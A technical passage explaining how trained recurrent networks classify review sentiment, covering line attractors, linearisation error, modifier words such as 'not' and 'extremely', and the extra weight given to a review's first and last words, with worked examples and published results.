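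They then averaged the input projection over 100 words of each kind and repeated the calculation at all of the roughly 500 fixed points. The average for neutral words was near zero. The averages for positive and negative words were larger in magnitude and had opposite signs all along the line. This matters because a network that separated positive from negative words only near the middle would stop counting them once a review had become clearly positive or negative.

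The averages don't show how the network treats individual words, since a hundred words with large weights could have the right average even if some of them had the wrong sign. A larger gap between the averages also doesn't mean a better classifier. A reviewer of the paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues pointed out that the gap varied between architectures, and that on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank the LSTM and the vanilla network seemed to show opposite trends in input projection and in accuracy. This can happen because a long readout vector can compensate for small movements, and accuracy also depends on how much the projections vary from word to word.

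Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the storage direction $r_1$ at every fixed point with $m$, the main direction of the line, and found that the overlap was high. Their baseline was a set of random unit vectors with as many dimensions as the hidden state. In 256 dimensions, such vectors typically overlap with any given direction by only about 0.06, where 1 means perfect alignment.

Part of this alignment follows from the existence of the line. If $h^*$ and a nearby point $h^* + \delta$ on the line are both fixed points, the linear approximation gives $J^{rec}\delta \approx \delta$, so $\delta$ is approximately a right eigenvector with an eigenvalue of about 1. Measuring the alignment is still a useful check, because the Yelp LSTM has other fairly slow modes that could have lain along the line instead. But the existence of the line doesn't constrain how words project onto $\ell_1$ in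 this way, so the input projections are the more informative result.

Aitken and colleagues extended the check to every mode in LSTMs trained on more than two labels. For each mode, they calculated the time constant and the fraction of the right eigenvector that lay within the set of fixed points. Only a few modes were both slow enough to last for an average document and well aligned with the fixed points.

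### Why this amounts to counting

The final score depends on the readout vector $w$. If only the slowest mode matters, a word adds

$$\beta(x) = (w^\top r_1)(\ell_1^\top J^{inp}x)$$

to the score, multiplied by $\lambda_1^k$. For a mode as slow as this one, that multiplier stays fairly close to 1 over an average review. Treat it as exactly 1, and the score is a constant plus the sum of $\beta(x)$ over all the words. That is a bag-of-words model, and rearranging the words of the review leaves the sum unchanged.

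Maheswaranathan and Sussillo made a similar comparison, but with $w^\top J^{inp}$, which gives each word's immediate effect on the score. In the two-unit example, with a readout of $(1, 0)$, the first word would have an immediate weight of 0.1 and a lasting weight of 0.5. The lasting weight is the relevant one except for words near the end of a review, whose transient effects have no time to fade.

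Counting also requires $\beta(x)$ to be the same at every point on the line, although both Jacobians can change from point to point. For example, a network might subtract 1 for every negative word, but add 1 for a positive word when the total is zero or above and 2 when it is below zero. Starting from zero, "good" followed by "bad" gives a total of 0, but "bad" followed by "good" gives 1. Word order would affect this network's total even if its line attractor were perfect. In networks that sort news into three categories, Aitken and colleagues found that the push from a given word was relatively uniform across the set of slow points, and concluded that word order has little influence in those networks.

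The test results that Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported are what one would expect if counting does most of the work. Here is the accuracy of the bag-of-words model on each dataset, followed by each network's lead or deficit in percentage points:

| Dataset | Bag of words | Vanilla | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.37% | −0.41 | +2.30 | +2.47 | +1.68 |
| IMDB | 88.53% | −1.45 | −0.57 | −1.67 | −1.60 |
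| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.74% | −1.65 | −2.00 | +0.51 | +0.35 |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat all four recurrent networks, although an LSTM outperformed it in later work by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo. On Yelp, the gated networks outperformed the bag-of-words model by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. Phrases such as "not bad" might explain some of that difference, since their meaning depends on word order.

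### Testing the linear approximation over a whole review

This account relies on an approximation that holds only near a fixed point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a single-step error of around 10%, but that is a percentage of the whole state's size, and counting depends on the size of the step. If a word moves the state by 5% of the state's size, a 10% error is twice as large as the movement. For a neutral word, predicting that the state doesn't move might be just as accurate.

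Over many steps the errors also build up. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) separates the two sources of error in any model that feeds on its own predictions. To first order, with $\epsilon_t$ for the new error made at step $t$ and $e_t$ for the error accumulated so far,

$$e_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + J e_t$$

The errors follow the same recursion as the words, with each new error in place of the push. An error along a fast mode soon disappears, but one that projects onto the slow mode lasts as long as a word's sentiment would, so the long memory that makes integration possible also makes the linear approximation fragile. If the slow mode has an eigenvalue of 0.999 and every step adds an equal error to it, the accumulated error after 175 words is about 160 times the error of a single step. If the errors have random signs, they partly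 cancel, and the typical total is about 12 times a single error. For a mode with a time constant of two words, even errors of the same sign add up to at most about 2.5 times a single error.

The linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original, but a linear model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained directly on the task was only around 3% less accurate than the LSTM. They inferred that the linearised version fails because of approximation errors rather than a lack of expressive power in linear systems.

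The inference is sound, but it concerns what a linear system can do, not what the LSTM does. A linear recurrent network adds up each word's contribution by construction, so its success mainly confirms that adding is enough for most reviews. The bag-of-words model had already shown this, scoring only 1.7 points below the LSTM on Yelp. The failure of the linearised LSTM doesn't refute the counting account either, because small errors in a running total would produce wrong labels even if the real network did count. But it leaves only local measurements to support the account: the input projections and the alignment of the eigenvectors. A linear model derived from the network that reproduced its labels over whole reviews would be stronger evidence.

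### Closer approximations

One way to reduce the errors is to linearise around the states that the network actually visits. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes such a procedure, which is a form of Newton's method. It begins with a guess at the whole trajectory, linearises the update at every guessed state, solves the resulting linear system to get a better guess, and repeats. In the notation used here, round $i+1$ computes

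$$h_t^{(i+1)} = F(h_{t-1}^{(i)}, x_t) + J^{rec}\left(h_{t-1}^{(i+1)} - h_{t-1}^{(i)}\right)$$

where the Jacobian belongs to the guessed state $h_{t-1}^{(i)}$ and the word $x_t$. Once the guess stops changing, the bracket is zero and the equation becomes the exact update. So a chain of linear steps can reproduce a nonlinear trajectory in full. The purpose of the method is fast parallel computation, however, and as an explanation it has a drawback: each text needs its own chain of Jacobians, so there is no longer one small set of fixed points that accounts for all reviews.

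*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) still uses fixed points, but trains the network and its linear approximation together. A small auxiliary network takes the current state of the approximation and outputs a point to linearise around. The approximation then takes one linear step, using the Jacobians of the recurrent network at that point. Training penalises mistakes on the task by either system, movement of these points under the update, and differences between the two systems' states. Penalising movement pushes the points towards fixed points, so there is no need to search for fixed points afterwards or guess which one is relevant.

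The tests used a GRU that had to remember three binary inputs and a vanilla network that had to integrate one of two noisy signals. The new approximation ran for entire trials without correction and still had a much lower error than standard linearisation, which restarted from the true state at every step. In the integration task, a single mode had an eigenvalue of 1 and the others decayed rapidly. That mode's left eigenvector overlapped strongly with the relevant signal and was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one.

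But joint training can change the network it is supposed to explain. In the memory task, Smith and colleagues found that the jointly trained network's fixed points were arranged differently from an ordinary GRU's, even when they started from a trained GRU's weights. The arrangement changed little in the integration task, and they didn't test sentiment networks. They also noted a theoretical gap that affects both their method and ordinary linearisation. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. An exact line attractor violates that condition at every point. They reported that this hasn't seemed to cause major problems in practice.

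In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) studied a GRU trained to classify the sentiment of IMDB reviews. Koopman theory represents a nonlinear system exactly with an infinite-dimensional linear operator. They approximated this operator with a finite matrix, fitted by least squares to predict each hidden state from the previous one. The matrix had four eigenvalues above 0.99 in magnitude: 0.9999, 0.9965 and the complex pair 0.9942 ± 0.0035i. These correspond to time constants of about 10,000, 285 and 172 words. They associated the first two modes with positive words and the complex pair with negative ones, and concluded that the attracting set has more than one dimension.

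The matrix agreed with the network's classifications on more than 99% of the test set. This is weak evidence about whole trajectories, because each prediction starts from the true previous state and covers a single step. Naiman and Azencot reported an error of 0.095, which is an average ratio of squared lengths and a different measure from the 10% from 2019. Its square root is about 0.31, so the typical error is nearly a third of the state's length.

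The four slow modes also call for caution, because a slow mode of the fitted matrix isn't necessarily a slow mode of the recurrent Jacobian. The fit leaves out the words, so its eigenvalues mix the network's own dynamics with regularities in the text. Naiman and Azencot also padded the reviews to 1,000 steps, although fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews reach 800 words, so a large share of the steps contain no word. Still, the result is compatible with the Yelp LSTM, which also had more than one fairly slow mode.

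*Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) points out that an LSTM's memory cell is always a weighted sum of the candidate contents from all earlier steps. Each candidate's weight is the input gate at its step multiplied by every forget gate since. This decomposition is exact and requires no fixed points or linearisation, but the gates and candidates depend on the preceding state, so the terms don't isolate the effects of single words.

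Other researchers have changed the architecture to make the analysis exact. In *Input Switched Affine Networks*, Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) removed the explicit nonlinearities and gave each possible input its own recurrent weights. This lets researchers calculate exactly how much each input contributes to the prediction. Later inputs can still alter that contribution, because their matrices multiply the existing state. Piecewise-linear networks are a compromise between these and fully nonlinear networks. They divide the state space into regions and follow an exact linear rule, plus a constant, within each one. According to *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026), the difficulty is that a network with many nonlinear units has an enormous number of regions. Just 20 units that can each be on or off can produce more than a million.

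## How negations and intensifiers change the effect of later words

If a network only counted words, shuffling a review's words would not change the label it predicted. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of Yelp test reviews and gave them to networks trained on normal text. Their best network, a GRU, lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy and the other gated networks lost similar amounts, while the bag-of-words model lost none.

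On normal reviews, the GRU scored 95.84% and the bag-of-words model 93.57%, a lead of only 2.3 points. Shuffling the words therefore lowers the GRU's accuracy by more than its entire lead. This is likely because a shuffled review still contains "not", but in front of a random word. A network that reacts to "not" will then reverse the effect of the wrong words, while shuffling doesn't affect a model that ignores word order.

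### Leaving the line and coming back

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced this sensitivity to modifier words, which change the effect of later words by pushing the state briefly off the line attractor:

1. A modifier such as "not" pushes the state off the line, to a point $h^{mod}$.
2. The input Jacobian at $h^{mod}$ differs from the one on the line, so a given word now produces a different push.
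3. The next sentiment word moves the state along the line by this altered amount.
4. Over the next few words the state relaxes back to the line, and words regain their usual effects.

A modifier such as "not" has to push the network's state off the line because position along the line already represents the running total of sentiment. If "not" only moved the state along the line, it would have the same effect as a mild complaint. A displacement perpendicular to the readout vector can record the modifier without changing the score.

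Since $h^{mod}$ isn't a fixed point, the researchers linearised only in the input:

$$h_t \approx F(h^{mod}, 0) + J^{inp}\big|_{h^{mod}}\, x_t$$

The first term is the state the network would reach with no input, and the second is the contribution of the word $x_t$. In a linear recurrent network, $J^{inp}$ is the same at every state, so no word can change the effect of another. This may explain part of the roughly 3% gap in accuracy between the LSTM and the linear model in the 2019 study.

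A sketch with two numbers shows how the steps fit together. Let $s$ be the position along the line and $m$ the displacement off it:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 + m_{t-1})\,v_t, \qquad m_t = \rho\,m_{t-1} + u_t$$

$v_t$ is the valence of the current word, $u_t$ is its push off the line, and $\rho$ is the factor by which the displacement shrinks at each word. The factor $1 + m$ corresponds to the input Jacobian. Suppose "extremely" has $u = 1$, "not" has $u = -2$, and both have zero valence. Then "good", with a valence of 1, adds 2 to the total right after "extremely" and subtracts 1 right after "not".

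The sketch also separates "not bad, good" from "not good, bad". Take $\rho = 0.79$ and ignore the comma. In the first phrase, "not" sets $m$ to −2, so "bad" adds 1 to the total. By the next word $m$ has shrunk to −1.58, so "good" subtracts 0.58, and the total is 0.42. The second phrase gives −0.42. Both signs are right, but the totals are small because "not" spills over onto the second adjective. (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted a richer model of this kind, with products of state and input, to the GRU itself.)

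### A toy language with two modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo invented a small language to study the mechanism on a task where they knew the right answer. Its sentiment words have valences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, like "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". Of its two modifiers, "extremely" doubles the valence of the next word and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. They generated reviews of 50 random words and trained a GRU to output the correct running total of the valences after every word. For example, "extremely good" had to raise the output by 2, and "not the the good" had to lower it by 1.

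Unlike the Yelp training, this training required the GRU to keep a running total, so, as expected, it formed a line of slow points with one marginally stable mode. The training didn't specify how to keep track of a "not", however. Both modifiers pushed the state off the line for exactly as long as their effects lasted, which was one step for "extremely" and four for "not". The input-only approximation also worked well, giving on average about 92% of the full network's change in output.

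The researchers then examined the eigenmodes at the fixed points closest to the displaced states. Three modes were well separated from the rest. One decayed very quickly, and the push from "extremely" aligned with its left eigenvector. The other two formed an oscillating pair, and the push from "not" aligned with them. A plausible reason is that the effect of a single decaying mode shrinks by the same fraction at every step, so it can't stay steady for four words and then stop. The effect of an oscillating pair can stay nearly constant at first and then fall.

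Alignment doesn't prove that the network uses these modes, so the researchers deleted them. They removed the part of $h^{mod}$ that projects onto a chosen left eigenvector, let the network process "bad", and measured how much the output changed. Deleting the one fast mode eliminated the effect of "extremely", and deleting the oscillating pair eliminated the effect of "not", even with neutral words between "not" and "bad". Each modifier in the toy network therefore depends on one mode or one pair of modes.

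### Finding modifiers in the Yelp network

Real reviews don't come with a list of modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for words that change the processing of later words. They started the Yelp GRU from a point $h^*$ on the line, fed in a single word, and computed the change in the input Jacobian:

$$\Delta J^{inp} = J^{inp}\big|_{h^{mod}} - J^{inp}\big|_{h^*}$$

They did this for the 10,000 most common words in the dataset and summarised each change by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distribution had a long tail of words with very large changes. The researchers counted every word with a norm above 0.1 as a modifier. They called this threshold arbitrary but reported that their results were not particularly sensitive to it.

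The words above the threshold include "not", "never" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". "Two" makes sense because it can come before "stars". "Worst" and "poisoning" are harder to explain, since they carry strong sentiment of their own. The norm doesn't show how they affect later words, because it includes every change in the Jacobian, even changes that don't affect the score.

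For that the researchers devised the modifier barcode, a list of numbers with one entry for each probe word $x$:

$$\text{barcode}^{mod}(x) = w^\top \Delta J^{inp}\, x$$

The product $\Delta J^{inp}x$ is the change that the modifier makes to the effect of $x$ on the network's state, and multiplying it by $w^\top$ gives the resulting change in the score. Suppose "good" normally adds 0.5 to the score and its entry in the barcode of "not" is −0.8. Immediately after "not", "good" then lowers the score by 0.3.

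The vocabulary had 90,000 words, so the researchers used only the 100 most positive and 100 most negative words by bag-of-words weight as probes. The barcode of "the" was close to zero throughout. After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", positive words became relatively more negative and negative words relatively more positive.

Like $w^\top J^{inp}$, the barcode captures only the immediate change in the score. It shows which words a modifier affects and in which direction, but not how much of the effect remains at the end of the review.

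To see how many kinds of modifier the network distinguishes, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo pooled the network's states after each modifier word and applied principal component analysis. They kept the components perpendicular to the line attractor so that the modifiers' own sentiment would not interfere. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance. They span a plane called the modifier subspace, where intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" lie on one side and negators such as "not" and "never" lie on the other.

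Small displacements in other directions hardly affect the 96.2%. The researchers also computed barcodes for the top ten components and noted that the seventh and ninth may contribute subtly.

### How long the effect lasts

After a single modifier followed by padding (filler input that carries no word), the state returned to the line within about 5 to 10 steps. Along the first modifier component, the displacement decayed with a mean time constant of 2.6 words, and along the second, with a mean of 4.3. The barcodes of the two components looked broadly alike, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo concluded that they differ mainly in speed. The word immediately after a modifier meets the full displacement. With more words in between, the average time constants leave the following shares:

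| Words in between | Faster component | Slower component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 3 | 32% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 1% |

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo wrote in one place that the scope of modifiers, the stretch of text they affect, lasts for "tens of tokens". In their discussion they put it at a few words, which fits their measurements much better. A modifier would need a time constant of about 14 to keep half its effect over ten intervening words. Time constants vary from word to word, so some modifiers' effects last longer than the table suggests, but the averages are far below 14.

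A full reversal would end sooner. In the two-number sketch, "not" reverses a word only while $m$ is below −1. Starting from −2, $m$ reaches −1 after about two intervening words at the faster rate and three at the slower one. After that, "not" only weakens the next sentiment word. The same applies to any network in which a reversal fades gradually, although the distance depends on the modifier's initial strength.

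Human annotations also suggest that a modifier's scope is a few words. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations*, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo cite on scope, Strohm and Klinger (2018) annotated 1,000 tweets to show which modifiers apply to which emotion words. They then tested a rule that extends a modifier's scope over the next $n$ words but stops at punctuation or a word like "but". The rule worked best with $n = 2$. They had expected a larger number because an earlier study of negation on Twitter had found an average of 3.8. They suggested that the difference might be because they looked only at emotion words, not at the full scope of each modifier.

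A deeper difference is that the scope of a negation depends on grammar, and distance is only a rough guide to it. Many systems extend the scope to the next punctuation mark or the end of the sentence, according to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020). *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that adds up hand-assigned word scores and searches backwards from each sentiment word for a negator. One version searches back to the nearest clause boundary. The other passes only over certain kinds of word, which depend on the sentiment word's part of speech. For adjectives, these include articles and forms of "to be", but not pronouns. The more cautious second version seemed to work better.

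One of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's examples, about the tracks on an album, contains the words "none of them approach being weak and are all stellar". "None" negates "weak", with four words in between, but not "stellar", with eight in between. If "none" acted on the Yelp GRU as a typical modifier, 39% of its displacement along the slower component would remain at "weak" and 16% at "stellar". The network would then negate "weak" too little and partly negate "stellar", which it shouldn't negate at all. This calculation leaves out any effect of the words in between, because the time constants come from runs with padding. The gates could clear the displacement early at a word such as "and" or "but", but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did not report a test of this.

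### Removing the modifier subspace

The barcodes and time constants describe what happens near the line after a single word. To test whether the modifier subspace matters in whole reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ran the GRU as usual but removed the hidden state's component in that subspace after every word. They used the top three modifier components here instead of two. They expected that removing the component would stop the network from processing modifiers but leave its counting intact.

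The researchers first tested the effect of removing the subspace on three short reviews. The first was "This movie is awesome. I like it." The second added "extremely" and "definitely", and the third added "not" and "don't". The intact network assessed all three correctly. With the subspace removed, the scores for the three reviews followed nearly the same path, as if the modifiers were not there. Across all the test reviews, removing the subspace reduced accuracy about as much as shuffling the words does. Removing three random directions instead, as a control, had a negligible effect.

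This is the best evidence that the network relies on the modifier subspace, because it comes from an intervention on complete reviews. However, the control is weak because three random directions in a 256-dimensional space contain on average only about 1% of the squared length of any displacement. Removing them would therefore do little whether or not the network relied on the modifier subspace. A stronger control would remove three directions along which the state moves as far as it does in the modifier subspace, but for reasons unrelated to modifiers.

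The GRU lost about 4 points when its modifiers were removed, which is more than might be expected, since the bag-of-words model scores only 2.3 points below the intact GRU. The removal may have damaged something else as well. Another possible reason is that the GRU learned its word weights together with its modifiers, so those weights needn't be the best ones for counting alone. If "not" often precedes "good" in bad reviews, for example, a bag-of-words model can compensate with a smaller weight for "good". The GRU can keep the full weight because "not" corrects it, and without that correction it can do worse than the bag-of-words model.

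Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated much of the analysis, but not the removal, on an LSTM. The distribution of Jacobian changes, the path back to the line, the layout of the modifier plane and the barcodes closely resembled those of the GRU. The update-gate network gave similar results, but the vanilla network had no clear modifier subspace.

### Does "not" reverse a word or shift it?

Linguists and engineers had proposed explicit rules for modifiers long before anyone looked for them in a trained network. Polanyi and Zaenen, in *Contextual Valence Shifters*, scored words such as "clever" at +2 and let "not" reverse the sign, so that "not clever" scores −2. Intensifiers add or subtract a point, so "deeply suspicious" goes from −2 to −3. Taboada and colleagues objected that reversal goes wrong for strong words, since "not excellent" is nowhere near as harsh as "atrocious". In their program,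 which scores words from −5 to +5, negation instead shifts the score by 4 points towards the opposite side:

| Phrase | Score without "not" | Reversal | Shift by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not good | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| Not excellent | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| Not bad | −3 | +3 | +1 |
| Not terrible | −5 | +5 | −1 |

*An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2014) compared reversing a phrase's sentiment with shifting it by a constant amount. It tested both rules on 2,261 negated phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which includes human sentiment ratings for individual phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversal differed from the human rating by 0.148 on average, and a constant shift by 0.145. Using a separate shift for each negator, and for positive and negative phrases, reduced the error to 0.139. A neural network that used the phrase's content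 had an error of 0.110.

Human ratings of shorter phrases fall between a constant shift and a full reversal. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, repeatedly asked people to pick the most and least positive of four words or phrases, and converted the choices into scores from −1 to 1. Negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.791. Stronger words shifted more, unlike in a constant shift, but much less than a full reversal would require. The effect also varied between words with similar scores. "Good", "easy" and "better" scored about the same by themselves, but "never good" scored −0.542, "never easy" −0.112 and "never better" +0.666.

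Maheswaranathan and Sussillo cited Zhu and colleagues to support the view that negation is better modeled as additive than as multiplicative, and listed this among the points on which their networks agree with linguistics. Zhu and colleagues' results support that view only weakly, since their two basic rules differed by just 0.003 and they described both as poor estimators.

Barcodes offer a more direct test. A barcode entry is the amount that a modifier adds to a word's usual effect on the score, so it can represent either rule. Write $\beta(x)$ for the usual effect of a word straight from the line. Under pure reversal, "not" would have

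$$\text{barcode}^{not}(x) = -2\beta(x)$$

so stronger words would have larger entries. Under a constant shift, all positive words would share one negative value and all negative words one positive value. Plotting the barcode of "not" against $\beta(x)$ for the 200 probe words would show which rule the network comes closer to, but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did not report that comparison. Even a clear answer would concern evidence about star ratings, which isn't quite the same as the meaning of a phrase. People may write "not bad" mostly in lukewarm three-star reviews, for instance, whatever the phrase means by itself.

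The other points of agreement are better supported. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo noted that negators and intensifiers differ in strength both in their networks and in the linguistic literature. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data, degree adverbs such as "very" changed the ratings of positive words by an average of only 0.201 and those of negative words by 0.166. For more than a third of these phrases, the change was too small for people to notice. *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022), a later study that extracts representations of short phrases from recurrent networks, also found that "very" tends to strengthen the polarity of adjectives and "not" to weaken it.

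The low dimension of the modifier subspace may limit how closely the network can follow human usage. If the change in the input Jacobian is roughly proportional to the displacement, every modifier's barcode is a mixture of the same two or three patterns. Negators can then easily differ in strength and duration. These differences would account for some of the variation in the human ratings, where "will not be" lowered positive words by 1.066 and "never" by only 0.650. But the network would have more difficulty making "never" raise "better" while "not" lowers it, because the two negators lie in the same part of the plane.

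### "Not bad", double negation and "zero stars"

The score for "not bad" is the sum of the sentiment of "not" itself, the usual effect of "bad", and the barcode entry for "bad" after "not". In the Yelp GRU, this barcode entry is positive for negative words. The researchers also compared predictions for "awful" and "not awful", and for "awesome" and "not awesome", and found that "not" changed the gated networks' predictions in both cases. These results don't establish whether the networks score "not bad" as positive overall. In Yelp reviews, "not" is probably evidence of a complaint, so its own negative contribution could cancel much of the positive barcode entry.

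People don't agree on a simple answer either. The survey interprets Zhu and colleagues' findings to mean that negators make negative words less negative but not positive. But the average shift of 0.791 in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data would move a word from −0.5 to about +0.3, and one from −0.83 to just below zero. A network that scored "not bad" as mildly positive and "not awful" as roughly neutral would match those ratings well.

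Double negation remains untested. The researchers kept their toy language simple by never letting one "not" follow another within four words, and they reported no such phrases for the Yelp GRU. In the two-number sketch with $\rho = 0.79$, a second "not" pushes the displacement further in the same direction, from −2 to −3.58, and "good" then contributes −2.58. Two negations would therefore make the phrase more negative instead of cancelling out. A real GRU could avoid this, because its input Jacobian changes the push from every word after a modifier, including a second "not", but it would need enough training examples to learn to do so.

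Combinations of different modifiers pose a similar problem. If the pushes from "not" and "extremely" simply added, the sketch would give "not extremely good" a displacement of −0.58 and a contribution of +0.42, which has the wrong sign. The trained GRU presumably learned a better way to combine them, since the toy language allowed this combination and the GRU tracked long random reviews correctly. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo analysed the modifiers only one at a time. Human ratings suggest that an intensifier should change the effect of "not" less than any of the rules would. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that "not very" lowered the ratings of positive words by 0.961 and "not" by 0.959.

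The phrase "zero stars" shows how specific a modifier's effect can be. The word "stars" has a large barcode entry for the first, faster modifier component but not for the second. "Zero" and "five" are both in the list of modifiers, and both push the state only along the first component. A short-lived effect is enough because the number comes right before the noun. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo inferred that the network can set how long a modifier's effect lasts separately for different words by adjusting how strongly each word responds to each component.

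The positions and barcode entries were measured, but this component's role in reading "zero stars" is an inference. "Zero" and "five" would have to push the state to opposite sides of the line to change the effect of "stars" in opposite directions. A direct test would remove only the first component and compare the scores for "zero stars" and "five stars", but the published experiment removed the whole subspace.

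Transformers can also respond to specific pairs of words. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a neuron in the small version of GPT-2 that activates on "hesitate" when it follows a negation, as in "don't hesitate". A neuron in an earlier layer responds to the negations themselves, such as "don't", "not" and "no".

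## First and last words, and a word-counting model that nearly matches the network

Modifier words are one of three sources of context that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found in the Yelp GRU. The other two give extra weight to the first and last words of a review. Adding all three to a bag-of-words model brought its accuracy close to the GRU's.

### The first words

Training adjusts the network's starting state $h_0$, the state before the first word, along with its weights. The trained $h_0$ lay far from the line attractor, which surprised the researchers, since a neutral point on the line would seem the natural place for it. Its barcode (the changes it makes to the effects of sentiment words) resembled that of "extremely", and it had a large component along both directions of the modifier subspace. The network therefore begins every review as if it had just processed an intensifier.

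If this displacement decays as fast as the displacements from modifier words, the extra weight is nearly gone after ten words, so it applies to roughly the opening sentence.

To test whether the displacement helps, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed only the part of $h_0$ in the two-dimensional modifier subspace. Accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points (68 reviews) on the test set and by 0.23 points (1,150 reviews) on the training set. Removing the part in a random plane instead had no effect.

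### The last words

Sentiment words at the end of a review carry extra weight because each sentiment word at first moves the score by more than its lasting effect, and the excess fades over about 50 words. By the time the network produces a label, the excess from a word in the middle of the review is gone, but much of the excess from the last words remains.

The two-unit network from earlier can show this overshoot. Its recurrent Jacobian is

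$$J^{rec} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the readout is the first unit. Suppose a word pushes the state by $(0.6, -0.25)$. The score rises by 0.6 at once. At the next step the second unit takes $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$ away from the first, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, for a total of 0.2. After $k$ more words, the word's effect on the score is

$$0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.5^k$$

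which runs through 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.425 towards 0.4. The constant 0.4 is the word's input projection, $1 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times (-0.25)$, and the other term belongs to the fast mode. As the last word of a review, this word counts one and a half times as much as it would near the beginning.

Overshoot isn't inevitable, since the push $(0.1, 0.5)$ in the earlier example did the opposite. In the GRU, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compared the initial and lasting effects of many positive and negative words and found that they consistently overshoot. They traced the excess to two modes of the recurrent Jacobian, with time constants of 6.63 and 19.57 words. A word with $k$ words after it then contributes

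$$\beta(x) + a_1(x)\,e^{-k/6.63} + a_2(x)\,e^{-k/19.57}$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the lasting effect and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the word's initial excesses in the two modes. After 20 words, 5% of the first excess and 36% of the second remain. Removing both modes reduced or eliminated the overshoot for "awesome", "good", "bad" and "awful".

The researchers then added 50 padding tokens to the end of every review, which lets the excess fade. Based on the time constants, almost none of the first excess and 8% of the second would remain. Test accuracy fell by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews, and training accuracy by 0.2 points, or 1,000 reviews.

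The test result is too small to mean much. These figures imply a test set of about 40,000 reviews, and the net loss of 20 is the number of labels that became wrong minus the number that became right. If 400 labels changed in all, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20. The loss of 1,000 training reviews and the net loss of 68 for the starting state would be much harder to explain by chance. The end-of-review effect helps on reviews that the network trained on, but its benefit on new ones is uncertain.

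A linear recurrent network could overshoot as the GRU does, since a word's contribution can depend on its distance from the end. But it could not use its starting state to emphasise the first words, because in a linear network $h_0$ only adds a constant to the final score.

The emphasis presumably reflects how people write. *Thumbs up?*, a 2002 study of film reviews, suggested that a review might open with a verdict, go on to the plot and close with a summary. *Language-Independent Sentiment Analysis Using Subjectivity and Positional Information* (2019) reports that opinions in film reviews tend to come near the end. *Statistical Inferences for Polarity Identification in Natural Language* (2017) scored the two halves of each review separately. In negative film reviews, the average sentiment was −0.0098 for the first half and −0.0930 for the second, so nearly all the negative sentiment came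 late. A classifier may not gain much from knowing a word's position, though. When the 2002 study tagged each word as belonging to the first quarter, the middle half or the last quarter, the results hardly changed.

### From the input Jacobian to a word count

To put these effects into a word-counting model, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first needed a compact formula for how the input Jacobian changes away from the line. Write $\Delta h$ for the displacement of the state from a point $h^*$ on the line. For small displacements, every entry of the input Jacobian changes in proportion to $\Delta h$:

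$$J^{inp}\big|_{h} \approx J^{inp}\big|_{h^*} + \sum_k \Delta h_k \frac{\partial J^{inp}}{\partial h_k}$$

This takes one matrix of derivatives for every unit in the network, which is far too many to interpret. But modifier words push the state in only a few directions. If $m^1, \dots, m^P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, then $\Delta h$ is roughly the sum of its components $(m^p)^\top \Delta h$ along them. Collecting the derivatives along each direction into one matrix $A^p$ gives

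$$J^{inp}\big|_{h} \approx J^{inp}\big|_{h^*} + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((m^p)^\top \Delta h\big)\, A^p$$

The model is bilinear because each correction, once multiplied by a word vector $x$, is a product of state and word, so it is linear in either one when the other is fixed.

The researchers fitted $m^p$ and $A^p$ to the GRU's actual input Jacobians after each modifier word, instead of computing derivatives. One term captured 83% of the variation, two captured 96% and three 98%. These figures apply to single modifiers that start from the same point on the line, so they don't show how well the formula works after several modifiers in a row.

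Multiplying by the readout vector $w$ turns the matrices into word weights:

$$w^\top J^{inp}\big|_{h}\, x \approx \beta(x) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((m^p)^\top \Delta h\big)\, \beta^p_{mod}(x)$$

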